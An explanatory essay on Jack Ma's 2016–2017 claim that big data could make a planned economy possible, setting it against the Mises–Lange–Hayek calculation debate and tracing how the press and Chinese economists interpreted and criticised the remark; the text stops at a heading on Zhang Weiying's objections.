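# Jack Ma's claim that big data and AI could make a planned economy possible

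## What would a planner need to know to replace a market?

Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in speeches in 2016 and 2017 that big data could make a planned economy possible, and that planning would grow over the next thirty years. Alibaba runs the online marketplaces Taobao and Tmall. By 2016 it was recording what its users searched for, bought and had delivered, and its affiliate Ant Financial was recording what they paid through the payment service Alipay. A company that runs an online marketplace and records what happens on it is called a platform.

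Big data means very large records of behaviour, such as purchases and payments, that companies or governments collect and analyse by computer. In a planned economy, a central authority decides what firms produce and who gets it, while in a market economy, prices set by voluntary exchange guide production. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that competition is itself planning by many separate people, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everyone.

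Economists have argued since the 1920s over whether a planned economy could allocate resources rationally without market prices, a dispute known as the calculation debate. From early on, some defenders of planning expected better computers to settle it in their favour. An economist writing on the blog Conversable Economist presents Ma's words as about the purest statement of that hope anyone is likely to find.

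### Mises and the missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and field, and whose citizens receive rations they can swap. Consumer goods would still have a sort of price. If smokers trade one cigar for five cigarettes, the state would have to respect that rate when it hands out tobacco. But machines, land, coal and iron would have no prices, because the state owns them all and nobody buys or sells them.

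Mises's best example is a railway. A new line makes it cheaper to move some goods, but it takes labour, iron, coal and machinery to build and run. A private company can compare the savings with the costs in money. The planners have two lists of physical quantities, such as hours of labour and tonnes of iron, and no common unit for subtracting one list from the other. They can still decide whether to build, but they would be relying on what the English translation calls "vague estimates". The same problem arises with nearly every product, because there is nearly always more than one way to make it.

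Mises granted that planners might know exactly which consumer goods people needed most. He also granted that if the same events repeated forever in an economy, planners might be able to run it rationally by copying the arrangements the old market had left behind. But he thought such an economy could exist only in theory, because tastes, techniques and supplies keep changing, and the move to socialism would itself change them.

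Mises argued that planners could not count costs in hours of labour instead, for two reasons. First, if two products each take ten hours in all but one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material, a count of hours treats them as equal, even though the one that uses more material costs society more. Second, hours differ in quality, and he saw no way to convert a surgeon's hour into a porter's without first looking at what people will pay for each. He also did not think that state firms could create real prices by billing one another. When the state's coal trust supplies its iron trust, he argued, no price can form unless each trust owns what it trades.

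### Lange's two answers

The Polish economist Oskar Lange disputed that last step. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), he agreed that planners need prices but argued that they can set the prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. A price in his sense is the terms on which people can have one thing instead of another, and such terms can exist even if nobody owns anything.

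The economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott set out the rules of Lange's scheme in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), a review of the debate. A central board announces a price for every input. Managers of state firms must take those prices as fixed, choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and set output at the level where the cost of making one more unit equals its price. Consumers shop and workers choose jobs as usual. The board then raises the prices of goods in shortage, lowers the prices of those in surplus, and repeats the process. According to a passage from Lange on the quotation site Quotewise, the board would in practice start from the prices it inherited and make small changes.

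Lange's scheme is ingenious, and for some decades many economists thought he had won the argument. But in a market, scarce steel goes to whoever pays most. Cottrell and Cockshott, who themselves favour planning, warn that if managers in Lange's economy together request more steel than exists, shortages could spread from plant to plant before the board finds the right price.

Lange's second answer appeared in 1967, two years after his death. In the 1930s Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe a whole economy. Lange replied that a computer could solve them "in less than a second". He treated the market as an old computing device that works slowly, overshoots and produces business cycles as it approaches a solution.

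Later in the essay he was more careful, admitting that some economic processes are too complex for any computer and would have to be left to the market. Consumer goods would still be sold through ordinary markets. A computer could forecast what those markets would do, but the planners would have to wait to see whether the forecast was right.

### A plan for two goods

Lange's equations balance supply and demand at a set of prices. The simpler equations of input–output analysis, which planners use to balance physical quantities, are enough to show the arithmetic.

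Take an economy with two products. Making one unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel (for tools and repairs, say) and 0.4 units of electricity. Making one unit of electricity takes 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of electricity. Households want 60 units of steel and 30 of electricity. Write S for total steel output and E for total electricity output. Each total has to cover what industry uses up as well as what households take:

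S = 0.2S + 0.3E + 60

E = 0.4S + 0.1E + 30

The first line rearranges to S = 75 + 0.375E. Putting that into the second gives 0.75E = 60, so E = 80, and therefore S = 105. The plan must call for 105 units of steel and 80 of electricity, far more than households will ever see. Both totals check:

| Use | Steel | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Making 105 steel | 21 | 42 |
| Making 80 electricity | 24 | 8 |
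| Households | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 105 | 80 |

A computer can reach the same answer by repeated passes. Producing just the 60 steel and 30 electricity uses up 21 steel and 27 electricity, so the targets rise to 81 and 57. Producing those amounts uses up more, which raises the targets to 93.3 and 68.1, then to about 99 and 74. The increases shrink with each pass until the totals settle at 105 and 80.

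The first Soviet input–output table, of 1960, distinguished 157 products, while one estimate put the true number at around 10 million. Cottrell and Cockshott, who made the best-known later defence of planning by computer, start from this gap. They would value every product by the hours of labour needed to make it, directly and indirectly, and they calculated that a supercomputer of the mid-1980s could do this for 10 million products in about 17 minutes. Textbook elimination would have taken about 1.5 million years on the same machine. Their method is faster because most products need only a hundred or so direct inputs, and the program can skip the rest.

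The small example also illustrates Mises's worry. Suppose an engineer offers a second way of making steel, which takes 0.3 steel and 0.2 electricity per unit. The plan would then call for about 110.5 steel and 57.9 electricity, which is 5.5 more steel and 22 less electricity than under the old method. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much labour, ore and coal go into each product and what else people could have done with them, which the physical totals don't show. A steelmaker in a market gets a usable answer from the prices of steel and electricity.

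But a planner with complete information could calculate prices without a market. In Lange's method, the planner chooses something to maximise, such as the growth of national income, lists the limits on every resource, and calculates a "shadow price" for each one. Hayek agreed that even a single mind that knew all the facts would need to attach a numerical index to each scarce resource and use those numbers to make decisions. If the planner can get all the facts, then, a computer can supply the missing prices, and Mises's objection is much weaker.

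### Where the figures come from

The plan for steel and electricity depends on six numbers, four for the recipes and two for the wants. If one is wrong and a unit of steel really takes 0.5 units of electricity, perhaps because the furnaces are old, the plan will still call for 105 steel and 80 electricity. Industry will then use 60.5 of the electricity, leaving households with 19.5 instead of the 30 the planners promised. Somebody at the steelworks might have noticed the mistake, but no amount of computing power would have revealed it.

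Hayek objected that no single mind ever has all the information needed to find the best use of a whole society's resources. With that information, he wrote, the problem would be one of pure logic. But facts about needs and circumstances are dispersed knowledge, which many people hold in fragments and no one holds in full. For example, one person knows of a machine that stands idle half the day, another knows of surplus stock that could keep a factory running when supplies are interrupted, and a shipper makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words or figures, such as what a worker learns on the job after formal training ends.

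Hayek thought statistics were the wrong way to give a planning office the knowledge it needs. Compiling them means grouping together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. For example, a table may list ten thousand tonnes of steel that is the wrong grade and in the wrong city. He concluded that many decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot", who then needs some way to learn what is happening elsewhere in the economy.

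Hayek used tin to explain how prices let people adjust to a shortage without knowing its cause. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A can manufacturer uses less tin because it is more expensive, and does not need to know what happened or where. Some buyers switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. To get the same result, a planner would have to find out about the mine, the new use, every user of tin and what each could use instead, and would have to do so again whenever something changed.

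Hayek allowed that one mind holding all the information might conceivably arrive at the same solution as the market. His argument is about whether anyone could get the information to that mind in time, so it does not depend on how many equations a planner must solve, and Lange's fast computer does not answer it. The economist Don Lavoie, who retold the debate in the 1980s from the Austrian side, chided Hayek for mentioning thousands of equations at all, because it left readers thinking that better machines would help.

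Cottrell and Cockshott think the machines help. So far as Hayek's case rests on the difficulty of sending and storing information, they say, it is out of date. Their 17 minutes do not include collecting the recipes, for which they propose a network of cheap personal computers, with a spreadsheet in every enterprise. This seems a fair answer about the recipes that plants already use, at least where managers know the figures and report them honestly. Their later full reply to Hayek, *Information and Economics* (1996), describes their work as extending Lange's essay of 1967.

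What households want is harder to know. If they want 60 units of steel, they want that amount at a certain price and with certain other goods on the shelves, and they would want a different amount if either changed. A planner who hoped to solve for everything in advance would need to know how everyone would choose in situations that have never come up. Cottrell and Cockshott side with Mises on this point. They call it unrealistic to suppose that planners could have such knowledge, and their own scheme lets shoppers' choices guide what the economy makes.

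Lavoie objects that much of the data a planner would need does not exist until someone tries a new process or puts a new product on sale. Cottrell and Cockshott accept that an economy needs such experiments but deny that only capitalists can run them. They suggest that a planned economy could reserve a share of its labour for people with new ideas, let two or more agencies allocate it so that someone refused by one could apply to another, and add whatever succeeds to the regular plan. Even under this arrangement, someone would have to try a new process before planners could enter data on it into the computer.

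## What did Jack Ma say in 2016 and 2017, and what did he mean?

Ma probably made his main remarks about planning on 19 November 2016 in Shanghai, to businesspeople from Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba has its headquarters. The event was the World Zhejiang Entrepreneurs Shanghai Forum, which was also the thirtieth anniversary meeting of the city's Zhejiang chamber of commerce.

The date and place come from two Chinese sources. The Zhejiang news site ZJOL (2016) published a provincial leader's address to the forum, in which he mentioned technologies unveiled "three days ago" at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. That conference opened on 16 November. In *Big Data*, Zhu Jiantian and He Yanxia (2020), who teach Marxist theory at a university in Sichuan, place Ma's remarks at the same forum and cite excerpts from his speech that the web portal Sina published on 19 November. They paraphrase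 the excerpts, so Ma's exact Chinese wording remains unconfirmed.

### Two versions of the Shanghai speech

Zhu and He paraphrase Ma as saying that people used to think the market was better than the plan. Ma expected that view to change over the next thirty years and the planned economy to grow larger and larger, because big data might make it possible to discover the market's invisible hand. Adam Smith used "the invisible hand" to describe how people who pursue their own gain can bring about a result that none of them intended.

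The Mises Wire article *Will "Big Data" Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* gives a longer English version. Its publisher, the Mises Institute, promotes the Austrian School of economics. The article mentions only "a recent speech", with no date or place, but the quotation makes the same points in the same order as the Chinese paraphrase, so it almost certainly comes from the Shanghai forum.

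In this translation, Ma predicts that "the planned economy will become increasingly large". With access to all kinds of data, he says, "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". After a cut in the quotation, he compares data to "an X-ray machine and a CT machine for the world economy". He concludes that in thirty years "there will be a new theory [on planned economy] out".

Mises Wire added the words in square brackets. Without them, Ma is predicting a new theory, which could just as well be about how markets work. Both versions keep his "may" or "might" about the invisible hand, a qualifier people can easily drop when they retell the claim.

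Ma's remarks have a strong reading, in which data lets planning replace markets, and a weak reading, in which data makes markets more predictable but leaves them in place. Suppose Alibaba's records suggest that a city is about to run out of umbrellas. On the strong reading, an authority orders a factory to make more and decides who gets them. On the weak reading, Alibaba tells the sellers, who can send more or ignore the advice, and shoppers pay the market price.

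The Shanghai remarks fit neither reading perfectly. Ma contrasted planning with a market economy that people had admired for a century, and he predicted that planning would gain ground, which suggests he meant more than better sales forecasts. But he also spoke of finding the invisible hand, which would no longer exist if planning replaced the market altogether. And planning could become "increasingly large" in an economy that still had many markets.

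### The X-ray and the CT machine

Ma's medical comparison best shows how he thought data would help. Before X-rays, doctors had to guess what was happening inside a living body from outside signs, such as a cough or a fever. An X-ray machine sends radiation through the body onto a plate, and bones show up because they absorb more of it than flesh does. But everything along a ray's path lands on the same spot in the picture. A CT machine takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer uses them to work out what lies at each point inside the body.

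Ordinary economic statistics have a similar problem, because they add together things that a planner might want to see separately. Say a statistics office knows that City A bought 5,000 items and City B bought 9,000, and that 7,000 of these were coats and 7,000 were umbrellas. The purchases could have looked like this, in thousands:

| | Coats | Umbrellas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
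| City B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 14 |

But City A could also have bought 3,000 coats and 2,000 umbrellas, and City B 4,000 coats and 5,000 umbrellas. The totals would be the same, so only someone with a record of each order, such as a platform, could tell the two cases apart. A platform can also record where the parcels went and what the buyers searched for first. Hayek had complained that statistics lose this sort of local detail, so the comparison answers part of his objection.

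However, a scan shows the state of a body, but not which treatment to choose. A doctor who sees a shadow on a lung still has to know what surgery or drugs would do, and what the patient is willing to go through. Similarly, the records may show that City A is running out of umbrellas, but somebody still has to decide whether to make more, ship some from City B or let the price rise. A good decision depends on what else people could do with the cloth, steel and lorries. Mises's railway planners, who had quantities but no common unit, were in the same position.

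Doctors also know roughly what a healthy lung looks like, so they can compare a scan with it. Nobody has an equivalent standard for a healthy economy, since the right number of umbrellas, for example, depends on the weather, fashion and the price of raincoats.

Ma spoke of the world economy, but Mises Wire describes what Taobao and Alipay collect as consumption data. An order record shows that a customer bought an umbrella, but not how much steel went into the ribs or whether the factory has a machine that stands idle half the day. A planner would need those facts too, and would have to get them elsewhere.

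### What else he was saying that autumn

Ma often talked about data in late 2016, usually without mentioning planning. On 13 October, at a computing conference in Hangzhou, he predicted new kinds of retailing, manufacturing, finance, technology and resources, according to NetEase's *Jack Ma* (2016). He was forecasting how companies would do business.

The same month, he proposed that China's top security bureau use big data to prevent crime. The trade magazine Chain Store Age reported this, citing Bloomberg, in *Alibaba co-founder urges China to use big data to fight cyber-crimes*. His proposal is somewhat closer to the strong reading, because a central authority would act on the predictions itself. But the police can do that without deciding how much of each product the country should make.

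At Wuzhen on 16 November, three days before the Shanghai forum, Ma said that data would be the means of production and computing would be productivity, according to China Daily's *What did the big names say during the 3rd WIC?* (2016). "Means of production" is a Marxist term for the tools, land and materials that people work with. In a Soviet-style economy, the state owns nearly all of them. Ma's phrase doesn't specify who should own the data, and Alibaba held an enormous amount of it at the time.

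In the Wuzhen speech, Ma also called the next three decades the most critical years. So he was already using a thirty-year horizon and Marxist vocabulary to talk about technology in general. That is some reason to doubt that he carefully chose "planned economy" as a technical term three days later.

### Guiyang and the sentence in the Financial Times

The boldest sentence attributed to Ma comes from John Thornhill's 2017 Financial Times column, *The Big Data revolution can revive the planned economy*. According to the column, Ma told "an economic conference" in 2016 that big data would "make the market smarter" and "make it possible to plan and predict market forces", allowing people to "finally achieve a planned economy". The first part of the sentence supports the weak reading, because a smarter market is still a market, but the ending supports the strong reading.

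The date is doubtful, because most of the sentence closely matches something Ma said in May 2017 at a big data expo in Guiyang. According to Zhu and He, the economist Zhang Weiying and others had criticised the Shanghai remarks, and it was unclear what Ma meant by a planned economy. At Guiyang he therefore explained that he meant an economy in which big data makes the market smarter, so that planning and prediction become possible. He said he did not mean traditional socialist planning.

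Ma probably made these comments in a panel discussion. For his explanation, Zhu and He cite a summit dialogue on machine intelligence, dated 26 May. The trade group USITO lists machine intelligence among the expo's five forums in *Big Data Expo Held in Guiyang* (2017), and says that Ma attended the opening ceremony but gave no speech there.

Thornhill's quotation therefore probably comes from Guiyang, and "last year" is probably a mistake, though Ma could have used the same phrases at an event in 2016. Thornhill can't have taken the sentence from Ma's speech in Wuxi on 10 September 2017, because a blog had reposted his column by 8 September.

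The ending of the quotation, "finally achieve a planned economy", is harder to trace. Nothing that Zhu and He quote from Guiyang corresponds to it. The exact phrase appears in a Mises Wire article, but the article's author uses it to describe what "some people" believe.

Kekenet's *Big Data May Revive the Planned Economy* (2017) prints Thornhill's column alongside a Chinese translation. The translator seems to have worked from Thornhill's English and not from a record of the speech, so the translation doesn't help much in establishing Ma's wording. The Chinese has no quotation marks around Ma's sentence. It translates "smarter" as *zhinenghua*, roughly "more intelligent" in the technological sense, while Zhu and He quote Ma as saying *congming*, the everyday word for clever. It also uses a different word for "predict".

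If Ma did say the whole sentence at Guiyang, he said it at the same event where he rejected the old kind of planning. In that case, "planned economy" would mean a market that people can forecast, and his claim would be much less bold than it looks in the column.

### Was he talking about AI?

None of the English quotations from Ma about planning mentions artificial intelligence. In the Financial Times column, Thornhill mentions AI just before the quotation, in a paraphrase saying that applying it to the data deepens people's understanding of the world as events happen. In Mises Wire, AI appears in the author's introduction.

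Others connected AI with the claim very early, though. He Da'an and Yang Yijun (2018), in *Research on the Thinking Mode of Government Macro Regulation in Big Data Era*, cite an article of 7 December 2016 whose headline sets Ma against the economist Qian Yingyi on the question of whether big data, cloud computing and artificial intelligence can revive the planned economy. And if Ma gave his Guiyang explanation in a discussion of machine intelligence, he presumably thought that subject was related to planning. But in his surviving words, he argues that having the data makes planning possible, and he doesn't describe an AI that would do the planning.

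### Which reading did he intend?

By May 2017, Ma was telling people to take the weak reading of his claim. Zhu and He go further and conclude that he meant the kind of planning that platforms do. A company that sees every transaction on its own site can forecast supply and demand and prepare for them. This is their interpretation, but someone who had built such a company would naturally think of planning this way.

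It would also make the claim far less controversial. Hayek described competition as planning by many separate people, and a platform that forecasts umbrella sales is another such planner. Sellers can profit from the forecast because they can still choose what to stock and what to charge. Lange allowed for something similar in 1967, when he left consumer goods to ordinary markets and used the computer to forecast them.

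It is less certain what Ma meant in November 2016. He explained himself only after economists had attacked him, so the explanation may have been partly a retreat. "Planned economy" was also the name of the system that China had spent nearly four decades moving away from, and many people in his Shanghai audience would have remembered living under it. He probably meant something bigger than better forecasts but had not worked out who would do the planning or how much of the market would remain.

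### After Guiyang

Ma returned to data in the Wuxi speech, at an exhibition on the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet). According to an abridged transcript in Qiu Mei's *The Internet of Things, Cloud Computing and Big Data Together Are the Real Future* (2017), he said that some people in the last century thought cars were what mattered, and others roads or oil, but all of them were preparing for the age of energy. In the same way, he said, cloud computing, big data and smart logistics all belonged to the coming age of data. He compared connected objects without intelligence to a patient in a vegetative state.

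In Qiu Mei's summary, Ma expected data to become society's infrastructure, its means of production, its productive force and even its "relations of production". Marx used that last term for who owns what and who works for whom, so Ma was going further than he had at Wuzhen. This is a sweeping claim about how society will change, but not a claim that a central authority should decide what firms produce. China Daily's *Jack Ma* (2017) focused more on another part of the speech, where Ma reassured sceptics that humans would still have a role.

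A May 2018 story from the Russian outlet Sputnik, which Yerepouni News reposted as *Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Karl Marx's Ideas to Life*, says Ma repeated the Shanghai forecast at a recent AI conference in Beijing. The remarks it reports are almost the same as those from 2016, including the contrast between the past century and the next thirty years, so the story may describe the 2016 speech with the wrong date and place. That makes it weak evidence that Ma went back to the strong reading after Guiyang.

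In July 2019, Ma told a business forum that data use would replace industrial energy consumption as the measure of economic development, according to Yicai Global's *Jack Ma Says Data Will Supplant Energy as Economic Growth Measure* (2019). A government could adopt that measure without planning its economy. It is unclear whether Ma ever withdrew his thirty-year forecast, though at Guiyang he had only narrowed its meaning.

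## How did the press and Chinese scholars take up the claim?

Within three weeks of Ma saying in Shanghai that planning would grow, Chinese journalists were asking whether the old planned economy could come back. On 7 December 2016, Sina Finance carried an article, apparently from the financial news outlet Yicai, whose headline set Ma against the economist Qian Yingyi. In their citation of the article, He and Yang give the headline's verb as *fuhuo*, "revive". The word suggests the strong reading of Ma's claim, because the system China had given up was one of state orders and ration coupons, not sales forecasts.

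People soon discussed the question without mentioning Ma. The editors who introduced Xu Chenggang's *Artificial Intelligence, the Industrial Revolution and Institutions* (2018) described a debate within China over whether planning could make a comeback, but did not name Ma, who had started it.

Ma's explanation at Guiyang seems to have made little difference at first. A year later, He and Yang still described him as one of those loudly calling for a return to the planned economy, and they found the furious reaction understandable. Zhu and He did take the explanation into account, and in the title of their 2020 article they named two possibilities, a "new planned economy" or a better socialist market economy.

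### Richard Liu's prediction

In 2017 Yicai interviewed Richard Liu, the founder of JD.com, one of Alibaba's chief competitors. According to China Banking News, Liu said his company's recent technical progress had convinced him that communism "could truly be achieved in our generation". He said robots would do all the work and create immense wealth, which the government would distribute so that nobody was rich or poor, and the state would own every company. He also promised that JD.com would not lay off any delivery staff but would move them to comfortable offices to do other work.

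Ma thought data would show people what the economy needed, while Liu thought robots would produce so much that the government could share it out. Liu went much further than Ma on ownership, but he did not explain how anyone would decide what the robots should make.

There is little sign that Chinese journalists discussed the two men together. China Banking News does not mention Ma in its account of the interview, and He and Yang discuss Ma without mentioning Liu. Liu's theme also had its own following. Kou (2018), an economist at Fudan University, wrote in *AI已经到来，共产主义还会远吗?* (roughly, "AI has arrived, can communism be far behind?") that people replaced by machines have three options: do what AI can't, retreat to markets too small to be worth automating, or work because they want to, as Marx imagined. Kou invited readers to treat the essay as science fiction if they preferred.

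Both founders also had reasons to please the government. Longreads' *China's Communist Government Has a Strong Hold on Chinese Corporations* (2020) includes a passage by a New Yorker reporter who interviewed Liu and noticed that he kept presenting JD.com's strategy as a service to the country. The reporter called staying in the government's favor a well-established habit among China's leading tycoons. Both predictions may still be sincere, but this habit is a reason not to put much weight on their socialist vocabulary.

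### Thornhill's column and its two headlines

Most foreign readers probably met the claim through John Thornhill's Financial Times column of September 2017. On 4 September, Paul Lewis's *Should central planners with big data be given another chance?* (2017) summarised the column under the headline *The Big Data revolution will not set the planned economy free*. Four days later, a blogger reposted the column under a headline saying that big data *can* revive the planned economy. Newspapers often give a piece different headlines in print and online, which may explain the difference.

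Thornhill was somewhere between the two. He thought that data from connected devices could, at least in theory, imitate the price mechanism by matching supply with demand. But he thought collecting data was much easier than using it well, as many failed government IT projects had shown. He also had doubts about innovation, because consumers can't leave a trail of searches and orders for a product that doesn't exist yet.

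The doubt about innovation, which Lavoie had raised in the 1980s, seems the more serious, because better computing would not remove it. Companies botch IT projects too, and a government could in principle learn to run them better. But a national planning system, unlike a company, would have no rivals to carry on if it failed.

Thornhill also told a story about bad incentives, a problem he did not list among his doubts. The Russian journalist Otto Latsis once visited a Soviet roof tile company with big plans for expansion and found that all the investment was going into a separate plant for destroying imperfect tiles, so that workers couldn't sell them on the black market. The planners had set that plant a high quantity target, which gave it an incentive to smash nearly perfect tiles. Better records alone would not have helped, because a planner could have known exactly how many tiles the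 plant smashed and still have rewarded it for smashing more.

The English-learning site Kekenet carried only part of the column. Its bilingual page uses the same verb, "revive", in its heading and stops immediately after Ma's sentence about finally achieving a planned economy. A Chinese reader of that page would have seen the boldest version of the claim without either of Thornhill's doubts.

### Other readings abroad

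*100 years after the Russian Revolution*, a blog post from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, is more cautious, saying that Ma "does not go as far as to defend central planning openly". It attributes to Ma the hope of a real-time understanding of the world and a much smarter market, which are the first parts of what Thornhill reported, but omits the ending about a planned economy. Without that ending, the weak reading is easy to reach, though Ma's Shanghai forecast is harder to reconcile with it.

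In the Wall Street Journal, by contrast, Andrew Browne (2017) connected Ma's remarks with a state project. Chinese technicians were working on a plan to use sensors and cameras to check machines' performance against industrial goals. Regulators would receive data from companies and could watch credit, investment and fraud in real time. Algorithms would "supposedly" help them steer the economy and prevent speculative bubbles. Browne wrote that the heads of Alibaba and Tencent promoted the project "in public at least", even though it required them to send huge amounts of consumer data to state centres. He illustrated this with remarks that he dated to a 2016 seminar and that match Ma's Shanghai speech.

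If Browne was right, the state wanted the data mainly to manage a market economy. A central bank that spots a credit bubble early can raise interest rates and still leave companies to decide what to produce. The statistics bureau's October 2017 agreement with Alibaba was even more limited, since it concerned the quality of official statistics.

The Sputnik story that Yerepouni News reposted came out on 13 May 2018, about a week after China celebrated the 200th anniversary of Marx's birth. It ran with a photograph of President Xi Jinping at the commemoration. An anniversary is a natural time to bring back an old quotation, which is one more reason to suspect that the "recent" Beijing remarks were the Shanghai ones.

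Several foreign writers also grouped Ma with two economists from Sichuan, Binbin Wang and Xiaoyan Li. *Will 'Big Data' make socialism possible?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, compares such enthusiasts to twentieth-century market socialists and puts Ma among people with "similar sentiments". *Left and Big Data*, a left-wing essay carried by the P2P Foundation, treats the old calculation problem as apparently solved but doubts that real-time planning is entirely desirable. Boing Boing's headline, *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies*, greatly simplifies Wang and Li's proposal.

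### Wang and Li's airport

*Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* (Wang and Li, 2017) does not cite Ma. Wang and Li had probably started work before he spoke, because they list a web page they consulted on 22 August 2016, three months before the Shanghai forum. They trace their central idea to the Marxist economist Cheng Enfu, who argued in 1992 for combining planning with a market.

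They did not believe that data alone could run an economy. They wrote that an economy isn't like the weather, and that planners who relied only on collecting data and forecasting from it would ignore human subjectivity. Without new institutions, big data would just be a larger version of mid-twentieth-century computers. They also rejected Soviet planning, partly because it served officials' preferences, and conceded with regret that the market is "by far the most innovative economic system".

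They illustrated their alternative, which they called "market-based, plan-driven", with the example of an airport. The state owns the airport, and its air traffic authority assigns take-off and landing times by order. The airport's managers set standards and tell airlines about passenger numbers. Airlines, private or public, decide whether to fly there and which routes to add, and they compete for passengers, who buy tickets in advance. An airline looks at how full its flights were last season before it adds or drops any.

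Wang and Li would extend this arrangement to the whole country through three state-controlled internet platforms, for data, online shopping and finance. They expected platforms to become monopolies anyway, since buyers and sellers attract each other, and they thought the state a more legitimate monopolist than a private company. The platforms' main aim would be to keep the economy running smoothly rather than to make a profit. Private investors could own small stakes but would have no say in decisions.

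| | At the airport | In the national scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The state owns | The airport | Three platforms |
| The state decides | Runway times and the layout of routes | Major infrastructure and basic research projects |
| The state advises on | Passenger demand | Demand for ordinary goods |
| Companies decide | Which routes and services to offer | What to make and how |
| Customers decide | Which flights to buy | Which goods to order |

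For ordinary goods, Wang and Li call the planning democratic because customers would direct production through their orders. For example, a supplier might advertise umbrellas printed with a customer's own picture on the platform. A shopper who wants one with her dog on it would place an order, and only then would the supplier make it.

Plain black umbrellas would come under what they call centralised planning. The platform would combine records of what people browse, buy, earn and spend, and where they travel, to predict how many umbrellas people in each region will want. It would publish the predictions in monthly, quarterly and annual catalogues, along with a real-time index of supply and demand. Factories would use these as a reference for their own decisions and then compete for customers.

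So the "centralised plan" for umbrellas is a public forecast that no factory has to follow. If the catalogue predicts sales of 10,000 umbrellas and three factories each decide to make 5,000, shops will end up with 5,000 too many. The factories could learn of the problem partway through from the index, much as they would from falling prices. Wang and Li admit that overproduction would continue, and suggest using the data to find buyers for the surplus in other places or at other times.

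The state would still have considerable power. Through its platforms, it would set the terms for sellers, police fraud and pollution, and recommend products from industries it wanted to encourage. A factory free to ignore the catalogue may still need to rank well in the search results. The state would also regulate the prices of raw materials and energy, which affect the cost of nearly everything else.

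For consumer goods, Wang and Li's proposal is close to the weak reading of Ma, but with a large difference, since the state would own the platform. The proposal is closer to the strong reading for infrastructure, research and energy, where Ma's data from shoppers would be least useful.

They are less convincing when they argue that big data can discover tacit knowledge. Their evidence is that shopping sites can predict a customer's habits from past purchases. But those habits have already left a record, and a planner can learn little from them about what a steelworker has learned on the job. They also praise big data for not needing to identify causes, which is hard to reconcile with their warning against relying on forecasts.

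### He Da'an's much higher standard

Of these scholars, He Da'an, an economist at Zhejiang Gongshang University in Hangzhou, addressed Ma's claim most directly. In their 2018 article, He and Yang criticized Ma for arguing from current technology and its prospects without a basic theory of why planning should work. They thought his opponents were mostly defending the market and attacking central control. They believed both sides should settle the matter by asking how precisely technology could allocate resources.

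He and Yang set an extremely demanding standard for a planned economy. The planner would have to predict the next period's total supply and demand, and also how each divides among products. Suppose people will want 7,000 coats and 7,000 umbrellas, and factories make 8,000 coats and 6,000 umbrellas. Supply and demand both total 14,000, but the plan fails by He and Yang's standard because there are 1,000 too many coats and 1,000 too few umbrellas.

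They conclude that this condition rules out planning, at least for now. They allow that precise allocation might become possible for particular goods, but planning those goods could disrupt the markets around them, and pressure from those markets might force the planned goods back into the price system. They compare planning a whole economy to reducing the nervous system, organs and cells to algorithms, to show how far technology would have to advance. They leave the question open until AI develops further.

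It isn't obvious that planning should have to allocate resources perfectly, since markets don't. Shops run out of umbrellas and throw away unsold coats, and He and Yang themselves say that no existing system allocates resources precisely. A planner who made smaller mistakes than the market would still have a good case. He and Yang are surely right that technology is nowhere near making perfect allocation possible, but that does not settle whether planning could do better than a market.

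He and Yang are much more optimistic about ordinary economic policy. They argue that the central government relies on incomplete and sometimes distorted figures from the provinces, and fills the gaps with judgement. If officials had data from every industry and used machine learning to process it, they could set taxes, spending and credit on better information. He and Yang insist that this is not a planned economy.

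Five years later, in *The Future Development of Digital Economy and the Vision of Market-typed Planned Economy* (2023), He Da'an called this distant possibility a "market-type planned economy." It requires that companies can get complete information and that new technology takes the leading role in allocating resources. He distinguishes it from a pure market, from a mixture of market and plan, and from the old system in which officials made decisions off the top of their heads. He calls it a vision because it is worth exploring in theory but will have no practical relevance for a long time, and he denies advocating a planned economy. The abstract does not mention Ma.

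The important change is that companies would hold the complete information, whereas the 2018 article had mostly discussed what a government could know. That brings He Da'an nearer to Hayek's idea of planning by many separate people, though not to his view that knowledge stays dispersed among them. It also leaves a version of the umbrella problem, because three factories that all know 10,000 people want umbrellas still have to work out how many each will make. He Da'an returned to related questions in a 2026 article with Li Huaizheng, published in the same journal, on how general-purpose AI might regulate a digital economy.

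## Do the objections of Zhang Weiying and others defeat the claim?

Ma's most prominent critic was Zhang Weiying, an economist at Peking University. According to Statement's *The Entrepreneur, Not the Price*, Zhang was the first economist in China to propose a dual-track price system, in 1984, when he was 24. Under that system, which China adopted, a factory sold its quota at a planned price and anything extra at a market price. Zhang thought of himself as a mainstream economist until 2008. That year, someone at a conference in Chicago told him he sounded like Hayek, and he replied that he had always thought this way (Li Chunli and colleagues, *聚焦张维迎* ["Focus on Zhang Weiying"], 2018).

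On 9 November 2016 Zhang debated industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, with Justin Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Zhang argued that officials can't know which technologies will matter. In the 1990s, for example, the government spent vast sums on a television industry whose cathode ray tubes soon became outdated, according to The Economist's *China's industrial policy Plan v market* (2016).

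Ma gave his Shanghai speech ten days after the debate, so Zhang already had most of his case ready. Going by Zhu and He, Zhang first answered Ma between that speech and Ma's explanation at Guiyang in late May 2017, but the exact date and place are uncertain.

### Zhang's paradox

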